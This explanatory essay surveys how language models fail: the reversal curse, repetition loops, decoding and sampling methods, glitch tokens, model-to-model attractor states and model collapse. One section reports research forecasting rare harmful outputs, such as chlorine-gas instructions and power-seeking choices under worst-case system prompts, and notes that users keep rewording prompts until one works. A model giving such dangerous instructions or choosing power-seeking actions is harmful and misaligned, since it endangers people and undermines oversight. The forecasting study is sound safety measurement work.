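Someone who can tell you that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer can also tell you who her son is. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 often couldn't do this. Asked for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, GPT-4 named a parent 79% of the time. It named the celebrity when given the parent in only 33% of cases, even though one correct answer in ten attempts was enough.

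GPT-4 might have learned to avoid identifying private individuals, which would lower the second figure. But Llama-1 base models, which had no such training, also did much better in one direction than in the other.

In a more controlled experiment, Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on 30 invented facts that put the description before the name, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne," with 30 paraphrases of each. The model named the right person 96.7% of the time when given the description, but produced the right description only 0.1% of the time when given the name. For another set of facts, which put the name first, the model was given the description and assigned the right name no more probability than a random one, so it hadn't learned even a weak link from description to name. Larger models did no better, and neither did models trained on other facts in both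 orders.

The likely cause is the training objective, which scores each token given only the tokens before it. For the sentence "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer", part of the loss is

−log q(Mary Lee Pfeiffer | Tom Cruise's mother is)

Training lowers this term, which strengthens the step from the son to the mother. No term in the loss rewards the step from the mother to the son, and the two steps can depend on different parameters. Consistent with this, *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that GLM, a model trained by filling in blanks, scored about 80% on a reversal task, while Llama scored 0%.

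In principle, a corpus that states every fact in both orders would solve the problem. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that even the entire internet doesn't do this, because most facts are rare and may never appear in the other order. They trained models on each text twice, once forwards and once reversed, with units such as names left intact. These models did far better on reversal tasks.

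It is unclear how much of this problem remains in 2026 models. Larger corpora contain more facts in both orders, and the question about Tom Cruise is now a poor test because the paper made it famous. Even GPT-4 can easily reverse a fact when it is in the prompt, so reasoning before answering could help if the model first recalls the sentence in its original order. But the question gives the model only the mother's name, and it fails to recall the fact from that name.

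People also find it harder to recall things backwards, such as the alphabet. But Berglund and colleagues don't know of any case in which people fail as completely as the fine-tuned models did.

### Do people match patterns too?

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) argue in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* that everyday human reasoning also relies heavily on pattern matching, in response to critics who often take errors like these as evidence that models match patterns while people reason. They gave 142 people and 46 models short scenarios with a choice of two words to complete them. In one scenario, the soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the soup gets either warmer or colder. The right answer is "colder", but people and models often chose "warmer".

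People were right 71% of the time overall, and irrelevant details affected their answers. For example, if something is north of Ali, it is still north of Ali after Ali turns around. People got this right more often when the thing was a distant city than when it was a nearby painting. Gemma-4-12b, a small open model from Google, also did worse on many of the categories that people found hard. Its results by category had a correlation of 0.89 with people's, where 1 would be a perfect match. Carelessness doesn't fully explain the human errors, because people in a second group tended to repeat their mistakes when they saw the same question again.

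Studdiford and Lupyan also examined the models' attention heads, the parts of the network that carry information from one token to another. Some heads responded mainly to content, such as whether a scenario mentioned a painting or a mountain, while others responded mainly to the relation that determined the answer, such as north or south. When the researchers switched off the heads most sensitive to content, the model's pattern of errors became much less like people's. Switching off the heads most sensitive to the relation had less effect than switching off heads at random. This shows that pattern matching makes these models resemble people, but it is only indirect evidence of how people think, because the researchers did not observe what happened in the participants' brains.

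Some of the human errors may not be failures of reasoning. When told that coffee was on the table and Ali turned on the stove, 79% of people said the coffee would get colder, but fewer than 1% said this about stew. People expect a speaker to mention only what matters, so they may have assumed the stew was there to be heated.

The strongest models in the study also resembled people less. DeepSeek-R1 was right 90% of the time and GPT-5.2 87%, because they avoided mistakes people made. Yet GPT-5.2 told Opper AI to walk to the car wash in all ten runs, while most people said to drive. If people and models both match patterns, they must often match different ones. People who have used a car wash have had to take a car there, while a model has learned mainly from text, in which a short distance is usually a reason to walk.

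## Why is the most probable text unlike what people write?

Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and someone tosses it 100 times. The most probable sequence is 100 heads. It is about 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails, because heads is 1.5 times as probable as tails and the two sequences differ in 40 places:

(0.6 / 0.4)⁴⁰ = 1.5⁴⁰ ≈ 11 million

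Yet 100 heads almost never happens. Its probability is about 7 × 10⁻²³, while the coin gives exactly 60 heads about 8% of the time. Only one sequence of flips has 100 heads, but about 1.4 × 10²⁸ sequences have exactly 60.

Similarly, anything a person writes is one of a vast number of fairly improbable texts, and the most probable text can be one that nobody would write.

### The typical set

Meister, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Locally Typical Sampling*, use this coin to introduce the typical set, which contains the sequences one should expect to see. Its definition depends on information content, which is minus the logarithm of an outcome's probability. In bits (logarithms to base 2), heads has an information content of 0.74 and tails 1.32. The average, weighted by how often each comes up, is the coin's entropy H, or 0.97 bits. A sequence x of n tosses is typical if its average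 information per toss is within a small margin ε of the entropy:

|−(1/n) log p(x) − H| < ε

With a margin of 0.06 bits, the typical set for 100 tosses contains every sequence with 50 to 70 heads, and the coin produces one of them about 97% of the time. The sequence of 100 heads averages only 0.74 bits per toss, so it is outside the set. For 1,000 tosses, the same margin covers 500 to 700 heads, and the number of heads falls outside that range less than once in a billion tries.

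*On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* (2022) defines the information content of a text in the same way, using the probability that a model gives it. The classic theorem about typical sets assumes that the odds follow the same rule throughout a text, which isn't guaranteed for a language model. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) uses a version without this assumption. In a long text sampled from a model, the average information per token is almost always close to the average entropy of the model's next-token predictions. If people write roughly as a model predicts, the average information per token in their text should also be close to that entropy, rather than as low as possible.

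### Greedy decoding and beam search

The simplest way to look for the most probable text is greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step, as sampling does when the temperature approaches zero. Beam search keeps several unfinished texts, and at each step it extends all of them with every possible token and keeps only the most probable results. In the earlier example of naming a city, greedy decoding picks "San" and misses Rome, the most probable answer. A beam search that keeps two texts keeps both "San" and "Rome", so it finds Rome. Neither method is certain to find the most probable text, because there are far too many possible texts to check them all.

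Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, tested both methods on GPT-2 Large. They had the model write 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens, each continuing the opening of a web page, and compared them with what people had written. The table shows GPT-2's perplexity on each kind of text and how often a passage ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row.

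| | Perplexity | Ends in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| People | 12.4 | 0.3% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.5 | 73.7% |
| Beam search, 16 texts | 1.5 | 28.9% |
| Sampling at T = 1 | 22.7 | 0.2% |

Beam search produced text that was far more predictable than people's, but much worse. Given a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, GPT-2 with beam search credited the discovery to researchers at the Universidad Nacional Autónoma de México, then repeated the university's name over and over.

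Searching more thoroughly for the most probable text can produce worse text. Meister and colleagues cite a study of machine translation in which the most probable translation was usually an empty one. This can happen because each additional token lowers the probability of the whole sentence. If each token of a ten-token sentence has a probability of one half, the sentence has a probability of about 1 in 1,000. If the probability of stopping immediately is 1 in 500, an empty output is about twice as probable as that sentence, even though the model will almost always write something when its output is sampled.

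Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, found similar loops in a model of their own. Under greedy decoding, 43% of the short word sequences in its text were repeats, compared with 0.5% in people's text. They also had the model predict each next token in human text. Its most probable token had already appeared in the preceding 128 words 62% of the time, compared with 49% for the token people actually wrote. Its predictions included about 11,600 different tokens, while the human text contained 18,900.

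### How much the coin explains

The coin argument is enough to explain why human text is less probable than greedy text. It may also explain much of what Welleck and colleagues found in single predictions. Suppose that at one point in a text, "the" has a probability of 0.4, and 60 words that haven't appeared yet have a probability of 0.01 each. Writers then use a new word 60% of the time, but the most probable token is "the". Even a model with perfect probabilities would repeat words too often if it always chose the most probable token.

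But the argument can't explain the last row of the table. If GPT-2 had predicted human text perfectly, text sampled from it at T = 1 would have had the same perplexity as human text on average, but its perplexity was nearly twice as high. GPT-2 gave too much probability to tokens people would hardly ever write, so its samples were more surprising than human text, although its greedy text was much less surprising.

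The coin example also doesn't explain why the most probable text is a loop instead of a dull but coherent essay. A likely reason is that repetition feeds on itself. Holtzman and colleagues found that each time a phrase is repeated, GPT-2 gives the next repetition a higher probability. This held for nearly every phrase they tried, even random ones.

This can be a reasonable prediction. Some human text does repeat itself, such as the chorus of a song. Suppose one text in 1,000 repeats a line endlessly, and in the others any line has a 30% chance of being followed by itself. After k repetitions, the odds that the text is an endless one are

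(1 / 999) × (1 / 0.3)ᵏ

After six repetitions of a line, the odds are about 1.4 to 1, and after ten they are about 170 to 1. An ideal predictor would then assign a probability close to 1 to the line appearing again. A model that starts repeating itself by mistake can therefore get stuck, because it uses its own output as evidence of what kind of text it is continuing.

Pipis, Garg and colleagues demonstrated this in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) with a small model trained on walks through a network of points. When one in 1,000 training walks only went back and forth between two points, the model became almost certain to keep going back and forth once it had started. Without those walks, its probability of turning back stayed about the same.

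### Other explanations

Holtzman and colleagues suggest that people avoid stating the obvious, as Grice observed, and so avoid making every word predictable. This seems true, but a model learns from what people wrote, so its probabilities should already reflect this habit. Holtzman and colleagues reply that a model predicting one word at a time will struggle to capture it. That may be true in practice, but in principle a model that conditions each word on all the previous ones can represent any distribution over whole texts.

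Meister and colleagues draw on research suggesting that speakers avoid words with very high or very low information content, to be efficient without being misunderstood. They predict that each word's information content will be close to the entropy at that point, which is the amount a reader should expect. In three collections of human text, the difference between the two clustered around zero. But any well-calibrated model would show an average near zero, whatever speakers are trying to do, so only the narrowness of the cluster supports a claim about people.

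For Welleck and colleagues, the main fault is in the training objective. Cross-entropy rewards good probabilities across the whole vocabulary and pays little attention to which token comes first, which is all that greedy decoding uses. It also trains the model only on human text, so the model gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes. They propose "unlikelihood training", which adds a penalty for giving probability to tokens c that have already appeared in the text, unless c is the right one:

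loss = −log q(right token) − α Σ log(1 − q(c))

This greatly reduced repetition, and people preferred the resulting text under beam search to text from an ordinary model with the usual remedies.

The result shows that training can remove repetition, but it is weaker evidence that cross-entropy caused the repetition. If people repeat an earlier word half the time in some context and use one particular new word the other half, an ideal learner trained with α = 1 would give the repeated word a probability of only one third. So this objective makes greedy text more like people's partly by making the model's probabilities less accurate.

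These explanations are compatible. The coin argument explains the gap in probability without assuming any fault in the model, while the loops probably require both a model that makes mistakes and feedback that keeps it repeating them.

### Sampling typical text

If people's text is typical rather than most probable, a program could try to choose typical tokens. Meister and colleagues propose a method for this called locally typical sampling. It calculates the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities and ranks the tokens by how close their information content is to that entropy. Starting with the closest, it keeps tokens until their total probability reaches a threshold, then samples from them.

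For the earlier example of what she poured herself a cup of, the entropy is 0.90 with natural logarithms:

| | Probability | Information content | Distance from entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 0.3 | 1.20 | 0.31 |
| Tea | 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Cocoa | 0.1 | 2.30 | 1.40 |

With a threshold of 0.2, the method keeps only coffee, even though tea is twice as probable. With a threshold of 0.5 it keeps coffee and tea, and with 0.95 all three. A token with nearly all the probability also ranks first, so the method still produces "York" after "New" if nothing else is plausible.

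The method requires every token's information content to be close to the entropy, which is stricter than requiring the average to be. For the coin, heads is 0.23 bits from the entropy and tails is 0.35 bits away, so with a probability threshold of 0.5 the method keeps only heads and produces 100 heads in a row. A high threshold avoids this by keeping both outcomes.

Meister and colleagues tested the method on stories generated by a version of GPT-2 Large. People rated these stories 4.15 on average with a threshold of 0.2 and 4.13 with a threshold of 0.95. They rated human-written stories 4.12 and stories from other sampling methods between 4.09 and 4.13. The standard error was 0.02, so these differences are too small to show that any method is best. The method's stories repeated themselves slightly more than human-written ones and about as much as those from the better setting of nucleus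 sampling, Holtzman and colleagues' method, which drops the least probable tokens.

### Measuring the distance from human text

Ratings of single stories can't show whether a model's stories are as varied as people's. *MAUVE* (Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) instead compares whole collections of text. Its measure, also called MAUVE, accounts for both text that people wouldn't write and human text that the model leaves out.

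The two directions of KL divergence measure these two faults, but either can be infinite, as one is for a model that always answers "tea". MAUVE avoids this by comparing each distribution with a mixture of the two. An equal mixture of the always-tea model's answers and people's answers includes some coffee and cocoa, so the divergence of people's answers from the mixture is only 0.10. MAUVE repeats the comparison for every proportion, plots the two divergences against each other on a scale where higher means closer, and takes the area under the curve. The score is 1 when the distributions are identical and approaches 0 as they become more different.

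Since almost every long text is unique, MAUVE can't count how often each one occurs. Instead, a language model converts every text into a list of numbers, and a program sorts similar lists into a few hundred groups. MAUVE then compares the number of human and model texts in each group, so it can miss differences within a group.

For the largest GPT-2, greedy decoding scored 0.02 on MAUVE, plain sampling 0.88 and nucleus sampling 0.94. Pillutla and colleagues also had 214 people compare pairs of texts from eight combinations of model size and sampling method. The ranking by MAUVE correlated at 0.95 with the ranking by how human the texts seemed, though eight is a small sample.

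One of their tests shows that typical probability isn't enough to make text seem human. They began each text with random tokens, then chose the rest so that the overall perplexity matched that of human text. The resulting text had a MAUVE score of only 0.06. In the experiment by Meister and colleagues, the stories with the highest average rating had a MAUVE score of 0.78, the lowest of any method, while stories generated with a threshold of 0.95 scored 0.96. The highest-rated stories were generated with a lower threshold, which may have made them good but less representative of the range of what people write.

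### Post-trained models

These results come from GPT-2 and other models of its time, which did not have the post-training that produces a chat assistant. Yang and colleagues compared base and post-trained versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 by their branching factor, which is the exponential of the average entropy per token. Like perplexity, it corresponds to a number of equally likely choices for the next token. Post-training typically made the branching factor two to five times smaller, and at the start of an answer it sometimes fell from 12 to 1.2.

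When the branching factor is that low, the most probable text is less unusual. A coin with a branching factor of 1.2 lands heads about 95.5% of the time. Ten tosses all land heads about 63% of the time, compared with 0.6% for the 60% coin. So when such a model gives a short answer, the most probable text may also be the one it usually gives. Over 100 tosses, though, this coin lands all heads only about 1% of the time, so a long answer will still rarely be the most probable one.

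Decoding settings also matter less when the model has few likely alternatives. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reports that on science and mathematics questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, changing the settings typically altered post-trained models' performance by less than 10%, but altered base models' performance by up to 31%. Post-trained models can therefore stay coherent while writing text close to what they consider most probable. Their answers are still unlike people's, which vary much more.

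### Loops in reasoning models

Ordinary chat models rarely get stuck in loops now. Pipis and colleagues found little looping in several of them, and cite earlier work that attributes the improvement to larger models and better fine-tuning data. But the problem has returned in reasoning models. The researchers gave nine open reasoning models problems from AIME, a mathematics contest for school students, and counted an answer as looping if it contained the same 30-token sequence at least 20 times. All nine looped under greedy decoding, including in 76% of answers from a version of Qwen with 1.5 billion parameters and 37% from one with 32 billion.

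OpenThinker3-1.5B, a small model trained on text written by QwQ-32B, repeated itself in a loop in 30% of its answers, compared with 4% for QwQ-32B. A perfect copy would have looped no more than the original, so the small model must have learned something wrongly. It also looped more on hard problems (51%) than on easy ones (13%).

Pipis and colleagues explain how this can happen. Suppose that at some point the original model takes the next step of a proof 70% of the time and restates a known fact 30% of the time. The small model can't tell which of five possible steps is right, so it divides the 70% among them. Each step then has a probability of 0.14, and restating the fact has 0.3. Greedy decoding would have made progress with the original model's probabilities, but with the small model's it restates the fact every time. More generally, if restating has a probability of p and there are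 n steps that the model can't tell apart, this happens whenever

p > (1 − p) / n

One of OpenThinker3-1.5B's failures looks much like this. When asked about pairs of letters, the model kept repeating that each pair goes in alphabetical order. The researchers sampled 50 new continuations from the same point, and GPT-5 judged that only one contained a useful idea, compared with 34 of 50 continuations by QwQ-32B.

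Loops can also form when no step is hard to learn. In another experiment, a small model had to search five equally good paths and should have chosen each a fifth of the time. It slightly preferred some of them, and mostly the same ones each time it returned to the start. Under greedy decoding, these small preferences repeatedly led it to the same dead ends, and it reached its goal only 44% of the time. When it chose with some randomness, it succeeded about 99% of the time.

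Raising the temperature makes loops much rarer in real models too, and most developers of open reasoning models recommend it. But if a model hasn't learned the right step, randomness only helps it find that step eventually by chance. In the experiment with hard steps, a model sampled at T = 1 took 67 steps on average, while a perfect learner would have needed 25. A small amount of reinforcement learning may not make loops rarer. Phi-4-reasoning looped in 43% of its answers, and a version with some additional reinforcement learning looped in 45%.

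Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) report in *Circular Reasoning* that reasoning models still frequently fall into loops, usually after reaching an impasse. The models begin to repeat the same idea in different words before they repeat the words themselves, which suggests that the loop starts before a check for repeated phrases would detect it.

Pipis and colleagues tested models with at most 32 billion parameters, so loops may be much rarer in the largest commercial models. Users of many of those models also can't choose greedy decoding, because setting the temperature to 0 often has no effect. A person stuck on a contest problem may also restate it several times, but will normally get bored and try something else or give up.

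## Where do rare and strange answers come from?

Choosing tokens with some randomness keeps a model from repeating itself in loops, but it also means the model sometimes picks tokens that no person would write. After "She poured herself a cup of", a model gives at least a little probability to every token in its vocabulary, including "gravel". The unlikely tokens form the tail of the distribution, and although each is rare, their probabilities add up. If 50,000 nonsense tokens each have a probability of one in ten million, sampling will produce one of them about once in every 200 tokens.

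### Why nonsense gets any probability

Softmax, the function that turns a model's scores into probabilities, gives every token a probability above zero because it uses exponentials, which are always positive. Training can push the probability of nonsense very low, but this reduces the loss very little. In the example above, moving all of the nonsense tokens' probability to sensible words would lower the cross-entropy by only 0.005 per token. If one of those tokens did appear in the text, a model that had given it a probability of one in ten million would incur a loss of 16 on that token. Leaving a word some probability therefore gives a lower expected loss when the training data can't rule the word out. The data usually can't, because almost every long passage occurs only once, and a word that has never followed similar passages may be impossible or merely unobserved.

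Models also can't produce every possible set of probabilities, because the list of numbers that describes the text so far is much shorter than the vocabulary. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) examines this limit, called the softmax bottleneck, which led GPT-2 to predict a queen who wasn't in the story.

A tiny model shows how a word that never occurs can still get a high probability. The model describes the text with a single number, h, and its vocabulary is "tea", "gravel" and "coffee", which have fixed numbers of 1, 0 and −1. It scores each word by multiplying the word's number by h, which gives h, 0 and −h. Suppose the text continues with "tea" half the time and "coffee" the other half. Any h other than zero makes one of these more likely than the other, so the best choice is h = 0. All three words then score 0 and get a probability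 of one third, even though "gravel" never occurs. Real models use lists of hundreds or thousands of numbers instead of single ones, so their errors of this kind are much smaller.

### Cutting off the tail

Software often discards the tail of improbable tokens, rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1 and samples from the tokens that are left. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. Nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold, such as 0.9. Min-p sampling keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction, such as a tenth, of the top token's probability.

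Suppose that after "a cup of", a model gives tea a probability of 0.55, coffee 0.28, cocoa 0.09, water 0.03 and broth 0.01, and that 50,000 nonsense tokens share the remaining 0.04 evenly. After "Her name was", 1,000 names share 0.96 and the nonsense tokens again share 0.04. The table shows what each method keeps.

| | "a cup of" | "Her name was" |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 40 | All 5 drinks and 35 nonsense tokens | 40 names |
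| Nucleus, 0.9 | 3 drinks | 938 names |
| Min-p, one tenth | 3 drinks | All 1,000 names |

Top-k keeps the same number of tokens in every context, so it admits nonsense in one and removes most of the names in the other. Nucleus sampling and min-p adapt better, but both remove water and broth. Raising the nucleus threshold to 0.99 would restore the two drinks, but also three quarters of the nonsense. Lowering the min-p fraction to one hundredth would restore them without any nonsense here, but elsewhere it would admit any nonsense token with more than a hundredth of the top token's probability.

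These losses add up over a long text. A writer who chooses an unlikely word one time in 25 will use about 40 in 1,000 words, while a model whose cut-off excludes such words will use none.

Finlayson and colleagues prove that a high enough cut-off removes all the nonsense. If a model never gives a token less than 90% of its true probability, it can't give any token more than 10 percentage points too much, because the total has to be 1. Any token above 10% must then be one that people do write there. In general, if the model's log-probabilities are never too low by more than δ, the safe cut-off is

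1 − exp(−δ)

Even this very accurate model would need a cut-off high enough to remove cocoa, which has a probability of 9%. In practice, people usually set cut-offs far lower, accepting some risk of nonsense in exchange for variety.

No cut-off can separate a good token from a bad one with the same probability, but a method devised by Finlayson and colleagues sometimes can. In the tiny model, tea, gravel and coffee each have a probability of one third. Suppose that no word's true probability is more than twice the model's. Gravel could then be absent from the text, because tea and coffee at one half each would also produce h = 0, and one half is only 1.5 times one third. Tea couldn't be absent, because h = 0 would require coffee to be absent too, which would give gravel a true probability of 1, three times the model's. The same reasoning applies to coffee. The method therefore keeps tea and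 coffee and drops gravel. In pilot tests on open-ended text, it did better than ordinary cut-offs, but only at settings close to greedy decoding.

### Mistakes that build on each other

If each token has a small chance ε of being a bad one, the chance of at least one bad token among n is

1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ

If each token independently has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, a 1,000-token answer has a 63% chance of containing at least one error. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) gives the example of a 1% chance per token, which makes the chance of at least one error more than 86% after 200 tokens.

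One bad token can also make others more likely, just as one repetition makes the next more likely. Suppose one web page in 1,000 is garbled, with nonsense for one word in ten, and ordinary pages have one nonsense word in 10,000. The chance that the first word of a page is nonsense is then about 0.02%. If it is nonsense, the chance that the page is garbled is about 50%, so the chance that the next word is nonsense rises to about 5%. Similarly, once a model has picked "accordion" after "The city of Paris is", more nonsense such as "Tuesday gravel" becomes more likely.

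Another worry is that models get no practice in pretraining at recovering from their own mistakes, a problem researchers call exposure bias. If a model handled its own mistakes badly, its answers should get steadily worse as they get longer.

A single mistake doesn't usually seem to ruin the rest of an answer. If one token in 1,000 were a mistake that did, fewer than 1% of 5,000-token answers would be sound. Yet reasoning models often do better by writing more, as the preview of o1 did with acronyms. Models can also correct themselves, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did after denying that 3 + 5 = 8. They get some practice at this, because people's writing contains slips followed by corrections and reinforcement learning trains a model on its own output. It is harder to establish how often they recover, since a long answer may be right because the model fixed its mistakes or because it made none.

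Bachmann and Nagarajan accept that checking and backtracking might solve the problem of accumulating mistakes. They argue that it is a more serious failure when training never produces an accurate predictor. Their example is a puzzle in which several separate paths lead out from a starting point. The model sees a shuffled list of the links and has to write out the path that ends at a given goal. Working backwards from the goal makes this easy, because only one path leads there.

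In training, however, the model predicts each step with all the correct earlier steps in front of it. To predict the fourth step, it only has to find the third step in the list and copy what comes next. It can learn this shortcut for every step except the first, where it has to choose a path. The shortcut also removes most of the training signal that could have taught the model to work backwards. With five paths, a model that has learned only the shortcut will choose the right one a fifth of the time, and will follow whichever path it chooses to the end without error.

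Transformers, the design behind most language models, failed in this way even on new puzzles of exactly the kind they had trained on, and so did a different design called Mamba. Training models to predict several tokens ahead fixed the problem in some settings. The puzzle is artificial, and a program could still solve it by having the model try every path. But it shows that an answer can be wrong from its first token and still be fluent after that, which the formula for accumulating mistakes doesn't capture.

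### Tokens the model has hardly seen

Some strange answers come from inputs containing tokens that were rare in training. Developers choose a model's vocabulary before training by finding strings that are common in a body of text, which may differ from the training text. A string can therefore get its own token but almost never appear in training. There are then few chances to adjust the list of numbers that represents the token, so the list carries almost no information about what the token means or how to spell it.

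The best-known example is "SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username. In early 2023, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins reported that when they asked a GPT-3 model to repeat it, the model answered "distribute". A person who had never seen the name could copy it letter by letter, but the model receives it as a token it has barely learned, not as letters.

### Conversations between two models

Two copies of a model talking to each other can also drift far from anything people write. Anthropic described this in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the tests it ran before release. It connected two instances of the model with an instruction such as "You have complete freedom". In at least 90% of conversations, they soon began discussing consciousness. They then thanked each other profusely, and by 30 turns most conversations had turned to cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, emoji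 or near-empty messages to represent silence. In 200 conversations of 30 turns, the word "consciousness" appeared 96 times on average, and one conversation contained 2,725 spiral emoji.

Anthropic calls this state the "spiritual bliss" attractor, meaning that conversations tend to settle into it, and reports that nobody trained the model to do this. The state also appeared within 50 turns in about 13% of automated tests that gave the model a specific task or role, including harmful ones.

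*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) discusses one proposed explanation, that each copy replies slightly more warmly than the other did. A human partner would probably change the subject, but if every message were 10% more effusive than the last, the thirtieth reply would be about 17 times as effusive as the opening message.

The spiritual content may also have appeared partly because the conversations couldn't end. When Anthropic let the models stop at any point, they stopped after about seven turns, typically having discussed consciousness and exchanged thanks but without the spiritual content. People usually leave after saying goodbye, so the corpus has few examples of conversations that continue for another 20 turns.

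Different models drift towards different kinds of messages. Ko and Geiping had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns and converted each message into a list of numbers that reflects its content. When a model debated itself, its final messages were closer to one another than to any other model's. This also held when the models had no side to argue. When two different models debated, some had more influence than others. Claude Haiku 4.5 drew others towards its habit of commenting on the conversation itself, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced.

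Models other than Claude also reach the spiritual ending. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) had seven models each hold 60-message conversations with themselves. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B reached the spiritual ending in the first half and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly didn't reach it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also classified the conversations, using phases that earlier researchers had drawn up, so it may have been biased towards finding them. Most of the models came out after Anthropic's report, so their training text may have included discussions of it.

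In Anthropic's own later tests, the subject varied by model. According to *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, an online digest of those tests, Claude Opus 4 most often talked about consciousness, Haiku 4.5 about the conversation itself, and Opus 4.6 about whether the two speakers were merely performing. The models seem to share a tendency to drift more than they share any particular topic.

### Rare answers at scale

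A rare answer can still reach many people. If a model gives a strange answer once in a million replies, that answer will appear about 1,000 times in a billion replies. A developer who tests the model on 1,000 prompts has about a 0.1% chance of seeing it. People mostly share the strange replies rather than the ordinary ones, so a screenshot shows that an answer occurred but not how often.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a way to predict such answers from a small test. For each prompt, they measure the probability that the model responds with a particular behaviour, such as giving instructions for making chlorine gas. This probability can be informative even when every reply is harmless. If the behaviour is one specific text, they can calculate its probability without the model having to write it.

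Most of the risk comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities, and these increase in a regular way as the number of prompts grows. If Q(n) is the probability that about one prompt in n exceeds, then for large n

−log Q(n) ≈ C × n^(−r)

where C and r are constants that the researchers estimate from the ten riskiest prompts in the test. Suppose Q is one in 100 million for 100 prompts and one in 10,000 for 1,000 prompts. The number of zeros has halved from eight to four. If it keeps halving with every tenfold increase, Q will be one in 100 for 10,000 prompts and one in ten for 100,000. A behaviour that the test would almost certainly never have produced would then be fairly easy to trigger with the worst prompt.

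The researchers tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, their forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value in 86% of cases. Across a wider range of test sizes, their method underestimated the probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the prompts. The researchers' method also worked fairly well on multiple-choice questions, forecasting how likely a model was to choose a power-seeking answer under the worst of many system prompts (a developer's standing instructions).

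An estimate accurate to within a factor of ten is useful when the alternative is no estimate. But the largest forecasts covered only about 1,000 times as many prompts as the test, far short of the billions of queries that models receive. The method also depends on users' prompts resembling the test prompts, but people who want dangerous information will change theirs until something works. Developers must also decide in advance which behaviour to measure, and few would have thought to measure mentions of goblins.

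### How rare human answers disappear

The tail also contains things that people do write, and training on model output can remove them. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues call this model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). It begins with the loss of rare cases and can end with a model whose output varies very little.

Chance alone can make rare answers disappear. Suppose one person in 100 mentions praying when asked what people do before leaving for work. One model gives each answer exactly as often as people do, and a second model trains on 100 answers sampled from the first. The probability that none of them mentions praying is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. If that happens, the second model never gives this answer, and neither does any later model trained only on its output. Over enough generations, every answer but one disappears. Washing, which 43 of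 the 100 people mentioned, has a 43% chance of being the one that remains, and breakfast has a 30% chance.

Shumailov and colleagues also fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia text, then trained each new generation on text generated by the previous one. Later generations wrote more text to which the first model assigned a high probability, but also some that it would never have produced. The models were therefore losing rare human text while adding errors of their own. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the fifth generation continued with text about something that had been translated into more than 100 languages. When each generation also trained on 10% of the original text, performance declined only slightly.

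The models generated this text by beam search, which favours probable outputs and so removes many rare ones, even without retraining. Ordinary sampling would probably have kept more of them.

Replacing all human text with model output is also unrealistic, because old web pages mostly stay online as new ones appear. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested both replacing the data in each generation and adding to it, using models of 9 to 125 million parameters trained on short children's stories. When new text replaced the old, the models got worse and worse at predicting the original kind of story. When it was added to the old, later generations did as well as the first or better. The extra data doesn't fully explain this, because models trained on equally large collections of purely synthetic text still got worse, though more slowly.

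For a simple statistical model, they also proved why adding data helps. With replacement, every generation contributes the same amount of new error, so after n generations the total is n times the first error. If the data accumulate, generation i contributes only 1/i² as much, because its text is a shrinking part of the whole. The total is then

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …

times the first error, which never exceeds about 1.64 however many generations follow.

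Rare outputs can still disappear when the average error stays limited. In an experiment with pictures of faces, accumulating data slowed the decline but didn't stop it. Later models still varied major features such as gender, but no longer seemed to produce details such as glasses. The experiment with stories is also a weak test of whether human text survives, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories.

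*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) seems to contradict the more hopeful result. It finds that collapse generally persists in mixed data unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. Much of the conflict is over definitions, as *Position* (2025) argues. Gerstgrasser and colleagues examine whether the error keeps growing, while *Strong Model Collapse* examines whether a model does worse than it would have with the same amount of real data. The error can stop growing and still be higher than it would have been with real data.

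How data are selected may matter more than either result suggests. Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* that variety can shrink towards zero even when the data accumulate, if each generation keeps only the outputs closest to some ideal. Their proof concerns bell-shaped distributions, not text, but people who post a model's answers online rarely post a random sample, and developers who train on synthetic text usually filter it for quality, which can remove unusual answers along with bad ones.

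## Why does fine-tuning make answers more alike than people's?

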